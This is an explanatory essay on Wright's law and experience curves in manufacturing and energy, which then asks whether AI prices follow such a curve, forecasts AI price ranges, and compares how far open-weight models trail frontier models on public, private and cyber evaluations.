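In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that each time a factory doubled the total number of planes it had built of a given model, the labour needed per plane fell by about the same percentage. Researchers have since found similar patterns in many products, from synthetic fibres to memory chips, and use them to forecast costs and to argue for subsidies to young industries. Other forecasters ignore production and assume that costs fall by a steady percentage each year. The two approaches fit past data about equally well, but only the first implies that a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it.

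### Wright's law and the learning rate

Wright's law states that

cost = a × x^(−b),

where x is cumulative production (the number of units ever made), a is the cost of the first unit, and b expresses how strongly cost responds to experience. If x doubles, the cost becomes

a × (2x)^(−b) = 2^(−b) × a × x^(−b).

Every doubling therefore multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), however many units the producer has already made. The percentage saved per doubling is the learning rate:

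learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b).

If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%, the figure that *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) uses for Wright's aeroplanes. At that rate, if the first plane took 100,000 hours of labour, the second would take 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the 1,024th about 10,700. Each further 20% saving requires the factory to double the total number of planes it has built.

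Wright's own claim was narrower than the modern law. It concerned the average labour cost of all the planes built so far, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. This makes little difference to the learning rate. If the average cost of the first x planes is a × x^(−b), their total cost is a × x^(1−b), and the latest plane costs about (1 − b) times the average. With b at 0.32, the latest plane costs about a third less than the average, but both costs fall 20% each time the number built doubles. A more important difference is that Wright looked only at better ways of making an unchanged design, according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016). Most later studies apply his law to whole industries whose designs keep changing.

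*Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* offers an explanation for the shape of the curve, in which engineers try methods at random from a fixed set and keep the cheapest one found so far. Suppose the chance that a random method costs less than c is proportional to c^k. After x tries, the cheapest method found will be near the cost at which x × c^k equals 1, so cost falls as x^(−1/k), which is Wright's law with b = 1/k. The theory also predicts that costs eventually stop falling, because the set of methods is fixed.

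### The rival rule and Sahal's identity

Moore's law originally described how many transistors fit on a chip. In its general form, it states that the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time:

cost = B × e^(−mt),

where t is the date in years and m is the rate of decline. Production doesn't appear in the formula at all.

In 1979 Devendra Sahal showed that the two laws become the same if cumulative production also grows exponentially. Let x = A × e^(gt), so that t = ln(x/A) ÷ g. Putting this into Moore's law gives

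cost = B × (x/A)^(−m/g),

which is Wright's law with b = m/g. The data can't show whether time or production lowered the cost, because each is a stand-in for the other.

The identity holds closely for solar modules, the panels that turn sunlight into electricity. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated that m is 0.121 and g is 0.318. The ratio is 0.381, and their direct estimate of b is 0.380. Their estimates for other technologies, converted to percentages, show how little the learning rate reveals by itself:

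| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Time for cumulative production to double | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk drives | 45% | 1.1 years | 47% |
| Transistors | 39% | 1.2 years | 44% |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 36% | 1.1 years | 38% |
| Solar modules | 11% | 2.2 years | 23% |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 1.9 years | 5% |
| Primary aluminium | 2% | 7.5 years | 13% |
| Milk (United States) | 2% | 99 years | 83% |

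Milk has by far the highest learning rate in the table, at 83%, yet it gets cheaper as slowly as aluminium because American farms take about a century to double the amount of milk they have ever produced. The 83% is also partly an artefact of how earlier production was estimated. Records rarely begin with the first unit, so Lafond and colleagues assumed that output had always grown at the rate seen in the data. For a slow-growing product, this adds a lot of past production and raises the estimated learning rate.

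### How well the rules predict

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each formula to the data up to a past date and comparing its forecast with what happened. The six formulas were Wright's law, Moore's law, a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay, a formula based only on current annual output, and two combinations of these.

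Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The formula based on current output was clearly worse at short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience matters in addition to economies of scale. However, the difference was small, and few of the technologies ever had a large drop in output, which would have tested this properly. A formula combining time and cumulative production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

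Across 37,745 forecasts, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. These factors follow from the square root of the logarithmic error, which started at about 0.17 and grew by about 0.025 a year. The choice of technology affected the error roughly ten times as much as the choice of formula.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, then worked out how large the errors ought to be. Earlier analysts had usually drawn a straight line through the logarithm of cost, which treats every deviation as temporary. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift:

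y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + u_t,

where y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change and u_t is that year's random shock, with standard deviation K. In this model, a bad year raises the expected cost in every later year.

Suppose a forecaster estimates μ from n past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. The shocks of those τ years add up to a variance of K²τ. The estimate of μ is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/n, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every year, which adds K²τ²/n. The expected squared error is therefore

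K² × (τ + τ²/n),

times a correction factor when K itself comes from a short record. With five past changes, the two sources of error are equal at a horizon of five years. At twenty years, four-fifths of the expected squared error comes from having misjudged the trend.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. The formula matched once they let part of each shock carry over into the next year. There was some sign that progress was slower than forecast beyond 11 years. They also found that technologies that improve faster are harder to predict, since K rises almost in proportion to the rate of improvement.

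Lafond and colleagues did the same for Wright's law with 51 of these technologies. They gave it an advantage by telling the forecaster how much producers would actually make in the future, and it still did only slightly better than Moore's law. Its squared error is

σ² × (τ + (future growth in ln x)² ÷ (sum of squared past yearly growth in ln x)),

where σ is the size of the shocks. If cumulative production always grows at the same rate r, the last term becomes τ²r² ÷ nr² = τ²/n, and the formula is identical to the one for Moore's law. Wright's law can do better only if past growth was uneven, and a running total rarely grows unevenly because one bad year hardly changes it. Aluminium output, for example, has a yearly growth rate that fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.256, but the figure for cumulative output is only 0.040.

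Not every study finds a tie. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 comparison in which Wright's law was far better, and other work that found costs falling exponentially even where experience didn't grow exponentially. The sample is also unrepresentative, because most of the data come from published experience curves, which people tend to draw for products that got cheaper. Many of the series record prices rather than costs, so they include changes in profit margins.

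### Solar modules

Solar modules are the best-known case. According to Farmer and Lafond, a watt of capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013, a fall of about 2,330-fold after inflation. The price had dropped by roughly 10% a year since 1980, but it deviated widely from that trend in the 2000s, a period in which materials became more expensive, as Nagy and colleagues noted. The module is only part of the cost of solar electricity, and the remaining equipment and installation got cheaper more slowly.

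Lafond and colleagues estimated a learning rate of 23%, close to the average of 20.2% in a 2013 review of earlier studies. Their two forecasts for modules, one from each law, were almost identical. The Wright's law forecast assumed that cumulative production would keep growing by about 37% a year, whereas most official and academic forecasters at the time expected solar deployment to slow down.

The error formula turns such a trend into a range of likely prices. Farmer and Lafond used μ = −0.10, K = 0.15 and 33 past changes to forecast the price in 2030, 17 years after their last data point. The logarithm of the price is expected to fall by 1.7, which takes the price from $0.82 to about $0.15 a watt. The basic formula gives a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33) = 0.76, and allowing for shocks that carry over raises it to 1.03. On this forecast, the 2030 price has about a 5% chance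 of being above the 2013 level, since that would take a deviation of 1.7, or 1.65 standard deviations. It has a two-thirds chance of being between roughly 5 and 43 cents.

Forecasts that didn't rely on past trends did poorly. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections, from computer models of energy and climate policy, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell 15% a year. Over ten years, that is a drop of about 80%, compared with 23% for the average projection. Extending the 10% annual decline in module prices would have given a drop of 65%, which is also too small but much closer.

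### Transistors and memory chips

In the data of Lafond and colleagues, the cost of a transistor fell about 39% a year for 38 years, or roughly a hundred-millionfold in total. Memory chips got cheaper almost as quickly. Transistors and memory chips had high learning rates, 44% and 38%, and chip makers also doubled their cumulative output about every 14 months, nearly twice as often as makers of solar modules. As a result, the yearly fall in cost was three to four times as large for chips as for solar modules.

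Such a long, smooth trend comes from a succession of technologies, which *The real cost of sequencing* describes as a series of overlapping S-curves. Each new manufacturing technique improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off, by which time another is ready to take over. This differs from Wright's factory learning to build the same plane in fewer hours, although the same formula describes both.

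The chip industry also used Moore's law to plan its research and development. A company that expected its rivals to double the number of transistors per chip every two years had to budget for doing the same. The trend was therefore partly a target, which makes it a poor example of costs falling simply because time passed.

Progress in chips also required increasingly expensive factories. *The real cost of sequencing* cites a rule that the cost of building one doubles about every four years, or 19% a year. Transistors could still get cheaper because the number produced grew by roughly 80% a year. If demand had grown more slowly, manufacturers would have had to spread each factory's cost over far fewer chips.

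The unit being measured also changed. Nagy and colleagues point out that a transistor in a modern chip may perform very differently from the separate component sold decades earlier. Counting each as one transistor makes the comparison possible but leaves out changes in speed and power consumption.

### Nuclear power and coal

The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, two years before solar cells had their first practical use, on a satellite. Over the following decades, the cost of electricity from American nuclear plants varied a great deal but generally rose two- to threefold, according to Farmer and Lafond. For several decades, expert forecasts of those costs were consistently too low by about a factor of three.

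Wright's law can describe costs that rise with experience only if the learning rate is negative. One reason costs can rise is that the product itself changes. Farmer and Lafond note that making electricity cleaner and safer costs money, so a kilowatt-hour from a later plant is in some respects a better product than one from an early plant. Complexity may also matter. When the parts of a design depend heavily on one another, engineers can't improve one without changing several others, so useful improvements are rarer.

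The price of coal, by contrast, has stayed within a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. After inflation, coal cost about the same in the 2010s as in 1890. But coal-fired power plants became much cheaper to build over the twentieth century. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) therefore separates commodities, such as the fuel, from technologies, such as the plant. Better mining methods can lower a commodity's price, but scarcity can raise it again.

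For their forecasting tests, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and left out 13 whose costs hadn't fallen significantly, including nuclear power, crude oil, maize and gas-fired power plants. The error formula works well for technologies already known to be improving, but a forecaster looking at a new technology doesn't know in advance whether its costs will fall.

### Does production cause the fall?

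Governments have often subsidised a technology to push it down its experience curve. This works only if producing more causes costs to fall, but an experience curve can appear even if it doesn't. When a product gets cheaper for some other reason, people buy more of it, so cumulative production rises as cost falls.

The economist William Nordhaus showed how large the error can be. Suppose costs fall at a rate h each year whatever happens, demand grows at a rate d, buyers respond to lower prices with elasticity ε (the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls 1%), and b is the true effect of experience. If production grows exponentially, the measured exponent is

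measured b = (h + b × d) ÷ (d + ε × h).

If the true b is zero, experience has no effect on cost, and a subsidy that doubled output would not change it. But with h at 5% a year, d at 10% and ε at 1, the measured b would still be 0.05 ÷ 0.15 = 0.33. That corresponds to a learning rate of 21%, close to the figure for Wright's aeroplanes.

The effects of time and cumulative production are hard to separate because the two usually rise together so closely that estimates including both become unstable. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, tried to get around this by studying American military production during the Second World War. Factories produced what the armed forces needed, largely regardless of price, and output rose steeply and then fell. Production of one Ford armoured car began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and dropped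 sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per vehicle kept falling as output declined, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current scale of production.

They assembled three sets of data: monthly labour hours for 152 aircraft, ship and vehicle series; early and late unit costs for 523 military products; and price indices for the branches of the War Department. For each set, they estimated the effect of experience with and without a time trend.

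| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, published in 2022, concludes that experience and the passage of time contributed roughly equally to falling costs. If the same split applied to solar modules, doubling cumulative production would by itself cut the cost by about 12%, not 23%.

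The evidence is weakest for contract prices, where the estimated effect of experience isn't statistically significant once time is included and disappears if each branch has its own time trend. The results also depend on how much the factories had produced before the war, although the share due to time stayed below about 70% under a wide range of assumptions. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer had no product-level data on research spending, so some of the apparent learning could be the effect of research that grew along with production. Other wartime studies disagree with theirs. One found that productivity at Boeing's Seattle plant stopped growing when production of the B-17 bomber was scaled down. Another found that new equipment explained much of the apparent learning in building Liberty cargo ships. Experience can also pass between firms, as it did among makers of memory chips, and a curve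 for one company doesn't capture this.

Gregory Nemet made a related criticism in a 2006 study of why solar modules had become cheaper. The most important causes were larger factories, modules that converted more sunlight into electricity, and cheaper silicon. Learning from experience only weakly explained these changes. Silicon, for example, could become cheaper because of developments in other industries. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* argues more generally that a curve with production as its only variable attributes the results of research to production and so overstates learning by doing.

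Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) extended this kind of analysis to the period from 1980 to 2012. Higher module efficiency was the largest single change and accounted for almost a quarter of the fall in cost. Among the underlying causes, public and private research contributed most over the whole period, and economies of scale were almost as important after 2001. Learning by doing contributed less. But they found that policies that expanded the market were essential, because a growing market gave companies a reason to pay for research and build larger factories. Subsidies can therefore lower costs even if workers learn little from making more panels, provided that companies expect the market to last.

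Despite these doubts, analysts continue to use experience curves for technologies with little or no production history. *Market Integration Pathways for Enhanced Geothermal Systems in Europe* (2025) uses an energy model to estimate how much geothermal capacity Europe would install at each possible cost, then calculates the learning rate needed to reach that cost. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) adds Wright's law to a method for estimating the cost of fusion plants and treats the learning rate as one of the uncertainties. This uncertainty is very large because nobody has built a commercial fusion plant, so the rate has to come from other technologies. From the first plant to the tenth, cumulative production doubles 3.3 times. The tenth plant would cost 42% as much as the first at the learning rate of solar modules and 84% as much at the rate of wind turbines.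 If fusion costs followed the pattern of nuclear power, the tenth plant would cost more than the first.

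## Whether AI costs follow an experience curve

The price of a fixed AI capability has fallen steeply for several years, as the prices of memory chips and solar modules did for decades. If AI followed an experience curve, forecasters could predict its price from cumulative production. But AI prices have fallen much faster than most measures of AI production have risen, and it isn't obvious what the unit of production should be.

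### AI against four older technologies

Roodman and Bye compare the 13-fold yearly fall in AI prices with price declines in four other technologies. They find that AI got cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing, six times as fast as compute, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity did in the century up to 1973.

The published figures are consistent with "times as fast" meaning a ratio of slopes on a logarithmic scale. According to TechSpot, lithium batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, a rate of ln 100 ÷ 33 = 0.14 a year. The AI rate is ln 13 = 2.56 a year, 18 times as much, so batteries took 18 times as long to halve in price. Yearly percentage declines are a poor guide to relative speed because no price can fall by more than 100%. They are 92% for AI and 13% for batteries, a ratio of only seven.

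The table converts the ratios back into yearly falls and repeats the comparison with two slower AI rates. Roodman and Bye found a 4.7-fold yearly fall for scores a model had first reached two years earlier, and Zhu's quality-adjusted index of the whole market fell roughly 2-fold a year (0.73 log points).

| Technology | Data | Yearly fall | AI at 13-fold | AI at 4.7-fold | AI at 2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
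| DNA sequencing | over two decades | 47% | 4 times as fast | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Compute | 1940–2001 | 35% | 6 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 13% | 18 | 11 | 5 |
| Electricity | century to 1973 | 5% | 54 | 33 | 15 |

AI leads in every column, but its lead over DNA sequencing on the market-wide index is small. The price of a given model fell about 10% a year in Zhu's data, more slowly than the price of batteries, so the record pace applies only to buyers who keep switching models.

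The cutoff dates also make the gap with AI smaller. Stopping in 1973 makes electricity's price decline look faster, because American prices rose for about a decade after that year's oil crisis. Stopping in 2001 probably does the same for compute, since AI chips have recently gained only about 30% a year in performance per dollar, compared with 53% in the older series.

The short length of the AI series, by contrast, makes AI's price decline look faster relative to other technologies. The series covers five years at most, whereas the other averages cover decades, including slow stretches. DNA sequencing, for instance, got cheaper far faster than its long-run average for a few years after 2007, when machines that read many fragments at once replaced the older method. A fair test would compare AI with the best three years of each technology. AI also cannot keep up its pace for the 33 years that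 batteries kept theirs, because a 13-fold decline each year would cut the price by a factor of more than 10^36.

### What would count as production

Wright measured experience by the number of aeroplanes built. For AI, it could be measured by the tokens that models have processed, the compute that companies have used, or the research that went into the models. Growth rates are enough for a rough comparison, because the running total of anything that grows at a steady rate soon grows at that rate too.

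At a learning rate of 20%, a 13-fold fall takes

ln 13 ÷ ln(1/0.8) = 2.56 ÷ 0.223 = 11.5 doublings,

so cumulative production would have to rise 2^11.5-fold, or nearly 2,900-fold, every year.

Compute has grown much more slowly. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Spending at the leading companies grows somewhat faster, quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

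Tokens are the closest match to Wright's aeroplanes, but companies publish token counts only occasionally. Google announced in May 2025 that it was processing 480 trillion tokens a month, about 50 times as many as a year earlier. Memory bandwidth is a more regular indicator. It is the speed at which chips can read a model's parameters, and it often limits how fast they can generate tokens. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that total bandwidth across AI chips is growing 4.1-fold a year.

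Research effort is the hardest to count. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, but most of what developers spend on compute for research and development goes to work other than final training runs, such as experiments. That spending might grow at a different rate.

If production grows G-fold a year and the price falls 13-fold, the learning rate is 1 − 13^(−1/log2 G).

| Stand-in for production | Yearly growth | Learning rate AI would need |
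|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | 86% |
| Training costs | 3.5-fold | 76% |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold | 72% |
| Memory bandwidth of all AI chips | 4.1-fold | 72% |
| Tokens processed by Google, 2024–2025 | 50-fold | 37% |

The mismatch is larger if experience is measured by the number of users. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. At one doubling a year, an experience curve would need a learning rate of 92% to explain the fall in costs.

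Excluding milk, the highest learning rate in Lafond and colleagues' table was 47%, for hard disk drives. At that rate, AI production would have to grow about 16-fold a year to explain the fall in costs. Only the token count grows faster than that, and its growth implies a learning rate of 37%, close to that of memory chips.

The 37% learning rate is weak evidence that experience lowers costs, though, because cheaper tokens also lead people to use more of them. Nordhaus's formula can give nearly the same rate with no experience effect. Suppose that research makes AI 13-fold cheaper each year regardless of output, that a 1% lower price raises purchases by 1%, and that demand at unchanged prices grows 4-fold a year. The measured exponent is then 2.56 ÷ (1.39 + 2.56) = 0.65, which corresponds to a learning rate of 36%.

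### Chips have a learning curve, but models are copied

The part of the fall in AI prices that comes from cheaper chips looks like an ordinary experience curve. Gundlach and colleagues attributed a 1.43-fold yearly fall to cheaper chips, or 1.3-fold if the correction suggested earlier is right. With computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, these figures imply a learning rate of 18% to 24%, in line with the 23% for solar modules. But on a logarithmic scale, chips account for only 10–14% of the 13-fold yearly fall in price. The rest comes from better models and competition between sellers.

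The cost of using AI falls mainly when developers release new models, rather than as existing models answer more questions. Ford needed less labour for each armoured car as its workers built more of them, but a language model's parameters are fixed once training ends, so its billionth answer needs about as much computation as its first. Engineers can still improve the software that runs an existing model, but this saves less. *Cost-of-Pass* found that innovations in models were the main source of lower costs. Small models lowered costs for basic arithmetic, large models for questions that need knowledge, and reasoning models for harder mathematics. Techniques applied to an existing model, such as taking a majority vote over several answers, rarely improved results enough to justify the extra expense.

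New models also explain why the price of a hard benchmark can stay flat for a year and then drop within weeks, as it did on FrontierMath. Wright's law would predict a smoother decline, because customers kept using AI throughout.

A new design also spreads at almost no cost. A rival can read a paper, download open weights or train on another model's outputs before serving any customers. The price an AI company can offer depends heavily on everybody's research and only loosely on its own past output, whereas in the aircraft industry the firm that had built the most planes had an advantage that others could only partly copy. Subsidising the use of AI would therefore lower its price less than Wright's law implies, apart from the effect of the revenue it brings in.

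Sales might do much to lower AI costs, since they pay for research and attract investors, as they did for solar modules. AI costs could also follow an experience curve even if better design is an important source of savings. The importance of design is evidence against the idea that costs fall because workers learn by repetition, but that explanation was already weak for solar power. Wright's law, which predicts costs from cumulative production, still forecast solar prices about as well as a time trend did.

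The unit of measurement is a more serious problem. Every kilowatt-hour does the same work, but two models that both score 75% on GPQA Diamond can differ widely in abilities the test doesn't measure. If developers tune cheap models to public benchmarks, part of the measured fall in price is a fall in quality. Transistors also changed over time, but newer ones were faster, so counting them as equal understated progress. Treating AI models with the same score as equal probably overstates progress, and Zhu's check for leaked benchmarks suggests the error could be large.

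Early premiums may also inflate Roodman's average, because his method starts a new price series each time a model reaches a new score. A battery price series that covers 33 years starts only once, so an early premium has little effect on its average.

### Extrapolating the price with error bars

A forecaster can extend the AI price trend without assuming that production causes it. Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model requires only the average yearly change, the size K of the yearly shocks and the number of past changes n. For AI from 2023 to 2026, the average yearly change is −2.56 on a logarithmic scale and n is about 3.

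Nobody has a reliable K for AI prices, but published results allow two rough estimates. Converted to yearly logarithmic rates, the endpoints of Roodman's ranges for games and mathematics run from 2.0 to 2.9, with a standard deviation of 0.45. If each rate is an average over three years of independent shocks, K is 0.45 × √3, or about 0.8. This is probably too low, because a cheap new model can lower the price on every benchmark at once, and the spread between benchmarks doesn't capture such shared shocks.

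The other estimate comes from GPQA Diamond, where the price after 18 months was about 15 times lower than the average rate implies. Dividing the natural logarithm of that gap, 2.7, by √1.5 gives a K of about 2.2. This is probably too high, since Roodman and Bye picked the example to show how fast prices can fall. The 9-fold to 900-fold range in Epoch AI's 2025 study would suggest an even larger K, but it rests partly on very short periods.

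With the expected squared error K² × (τ + τ²/n), the price of a fixed capability has a two-thirds chance of falling by a factor in these ranges:

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range if K = 0.8 | Range if K = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13-fold | 5 to 33 | 1 to 160 |
| 2 | 170-fold | 40 to 730 | 3 to 9,400 |
| 3 | 2,200-fold | 310 to 16,000 | 10 to 480,000 |

Even with the smaller K, the top of the range is about 50 times the bottom after three years. With only three past changes to learn from, half of the expected squared error at three years comes from misjudging the trend.

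The random walk is an imperfect fit for AI prices. It treats rises and falls around the trend as equally likely, but the lowest price of a given score seldom rises, because an old model usually stays on sale when a better one appears. The low end of the wide ranges is therefore too pessimistic. The random walk also has a constant trend, whereas the price of any one score falls more slowly as the score gets older. For a capability that a model first reached two years ago, a 4.7-fold fall is a better central forecast for the next year, with a range of about 2-fold to 12-fold when K is 0.8.

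These ranges look less alarming when converted to errors in dates. Suppose the 13-fold trend predicts that a capability will become cheap enough for a small group to use in two years. An error of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the price moves that date by about seven months if K is 0.8 and about 19 months if K is 2.2. For the solar forecast to 2030, the same conversion gives an error of about ten years, because solar prices fall much more slowly.

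## How many months followers trail the leading models

The lag measures how soon a second developer can build a capability that somebody already sells, whereas a price forecast shows when people will be able to afford it. Published lags for 2026 range from about two to ten months. They differ partly because researchers use different tests and partly because they choose different start and end points.

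### Looking back and looking forward

The *backward-looking lag* is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The *forward-looking lag* is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. If L(t) is the leader's capability at date t and F(t) the follower's, the backward-looking lag B and the forward-looking lag A satisfy

F(t) = L(t − B) and F(t + A) = L(t).

If the follower retraces the leader's path with a constant delay, A and B both equal that delay. When progress comes in jumps, A and B can differ widely.

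On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150 on the ECI. The best open-weight model in Epoch AI's data that day was a two-week-old version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which scores 145.8. Closed models had reached that level by April, when OpenAI released o3, so the backward-looking lag was about four months. But no open-weight model passed 150 until the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, making the forward-looking lag more than eight months. A forecast based on the four-month lag would have predicted a match in December 2025. GPT-5 had jumped 2.6 points above xAI's month-old Grok 4, while the best open-weight score rose by less than a point between July and December.

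Researchers nearly always report the backward-looking lag, because they can't know the forward-looking one until somebody catches up. Averaging only the completed cases leaves out every lead that is still open, including the longest ones.

Even the backward-looking lag depends on the start date. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 on the ECI in April 2026, effectively tying GPT-5, which had reached that level eight months earlier. But the closed frontier stayed at 150 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, less than five months before GLM-5.1 came out. The definition yaroslavvb uses measures the lag from when the frontier first reached a level, and Epoch AI's 2026 method measures it from when the frontier was last at that level.

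### Which leader and which follower

In 2026 the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and the best closed ones from American companies, so the gap between open and closed models is roughly the same as the gap between China and the United States. The two gaps were different in 2024. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an American open-weight model, matched the best closed model on the ECI until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. A few months earlier, China's DeepSeek-V2 had only just caught up with GPT-4, which was 14 months old.

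China's closed models are no closer to the American frontier than its open ones. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 at the end of March 2026, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 three weeks later.

The gaps between leading American companies are much shorter. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released models that score above 155. Google followed two weeks later, and Meta on 8 April. No Chinese model in Epoch AI's data had reached 155 by late May. Each score has a margin of error of about three points or more, so the order of the first three companies means little. A leading developer was therefore weeks ahead of its nearest rival and months ahead of open-weight models.

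### The general indices

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many months open-weight models had trailed closed ones since January 2023. At each ECI level that both groups had reached, it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to match it. An open-weight model counted as a match once the difference in scores was not statistically significant. The average lag was 3.5 months, which Epoch AI reports as three, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months.

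Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the closed model.

The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap has widened, since the two estimates cover different periods and use different rules. The stricter estimate of six months fits the scores better, because the average gap was 8 points and the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, or 8 points in nearly seven months. Under the lenient rule, a follower counts as level if it beats the older model in just 5% of the resampled comparisons, so noisier data make the lag look shorter.

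The series that yaroslavvb built from the Intelligence Index shows a much larger change. It includes only the 23 open-weight models, out of 324, that beat every earlier one. The lag was 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June.

The starting point of that series is doubtful. On the Intelligence Index, DeepSeek V3 matches Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024. On the ECI, it is more than five points ahead of Claude 3 Opus, and the first closed models to beat DeepSeek V3 were OpenAI's o1 previews in September 2024, a lag of three and a half months. As yaroslavvb warns, the current Intelligence Index uses tests that are very hard for old models, so their scores bunch together near the bottom and their order is noisy. This may explain much of the apparent narrowing since 2024. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the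 UK government's AI Security Institute also describes a narrowing gap, but to between four and eight months.

### Public and private tests

The measured lag is longer when testers use questions that developers haven't seen. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, roughly level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked about two months behind.

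CAISI's method resembles the one behind the ECI, but it estimates a difficulty for each question instead of each benchmark and leaves out the slope α. CAISI applied it to 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not select ones that made DeepSeek look bad. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times DeepSeek's.

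The individual scores show where the two estimates differ. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 92%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which only a few outside parties may have seen, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

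A wider comparison in 2026 covered nine public and eight private benchmarks. It measured the lag from when a closed model first passed a given score to when an open-weight model did. The lag was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. In both groups it was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since. This is hard to reconcile with the Intelligence Index series, in which the lag peaked only a few weeks before R1.

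The private figure may be somewhat too high. Some of the "private" questions have leaked to closed developers, which would have let closed models pass a threshold earlier than their ability warranted. Deciding which crossings to count also took many judgement calls, most of which a language model made. But CAISI reached a similar figure with its own questions and procedure, so most of the difference between public and private tests is probably real.

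### Cyber skills

The most careful measurement of the lag in hacking and related skills is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which gives a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Part of the evaluation is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The tasks span four levels of difficulty, from 18 that a technically trained person without much security experience could solve to eight that usually need over ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

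The other part is a set of simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it came out. The upper end of AISI's range therefore applies to GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek's lag on this test was longer.

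AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill. The reason matters little to an attacker, but a developer may be able to fix poor planning with better software around the model, which would shorten the lag without new training.

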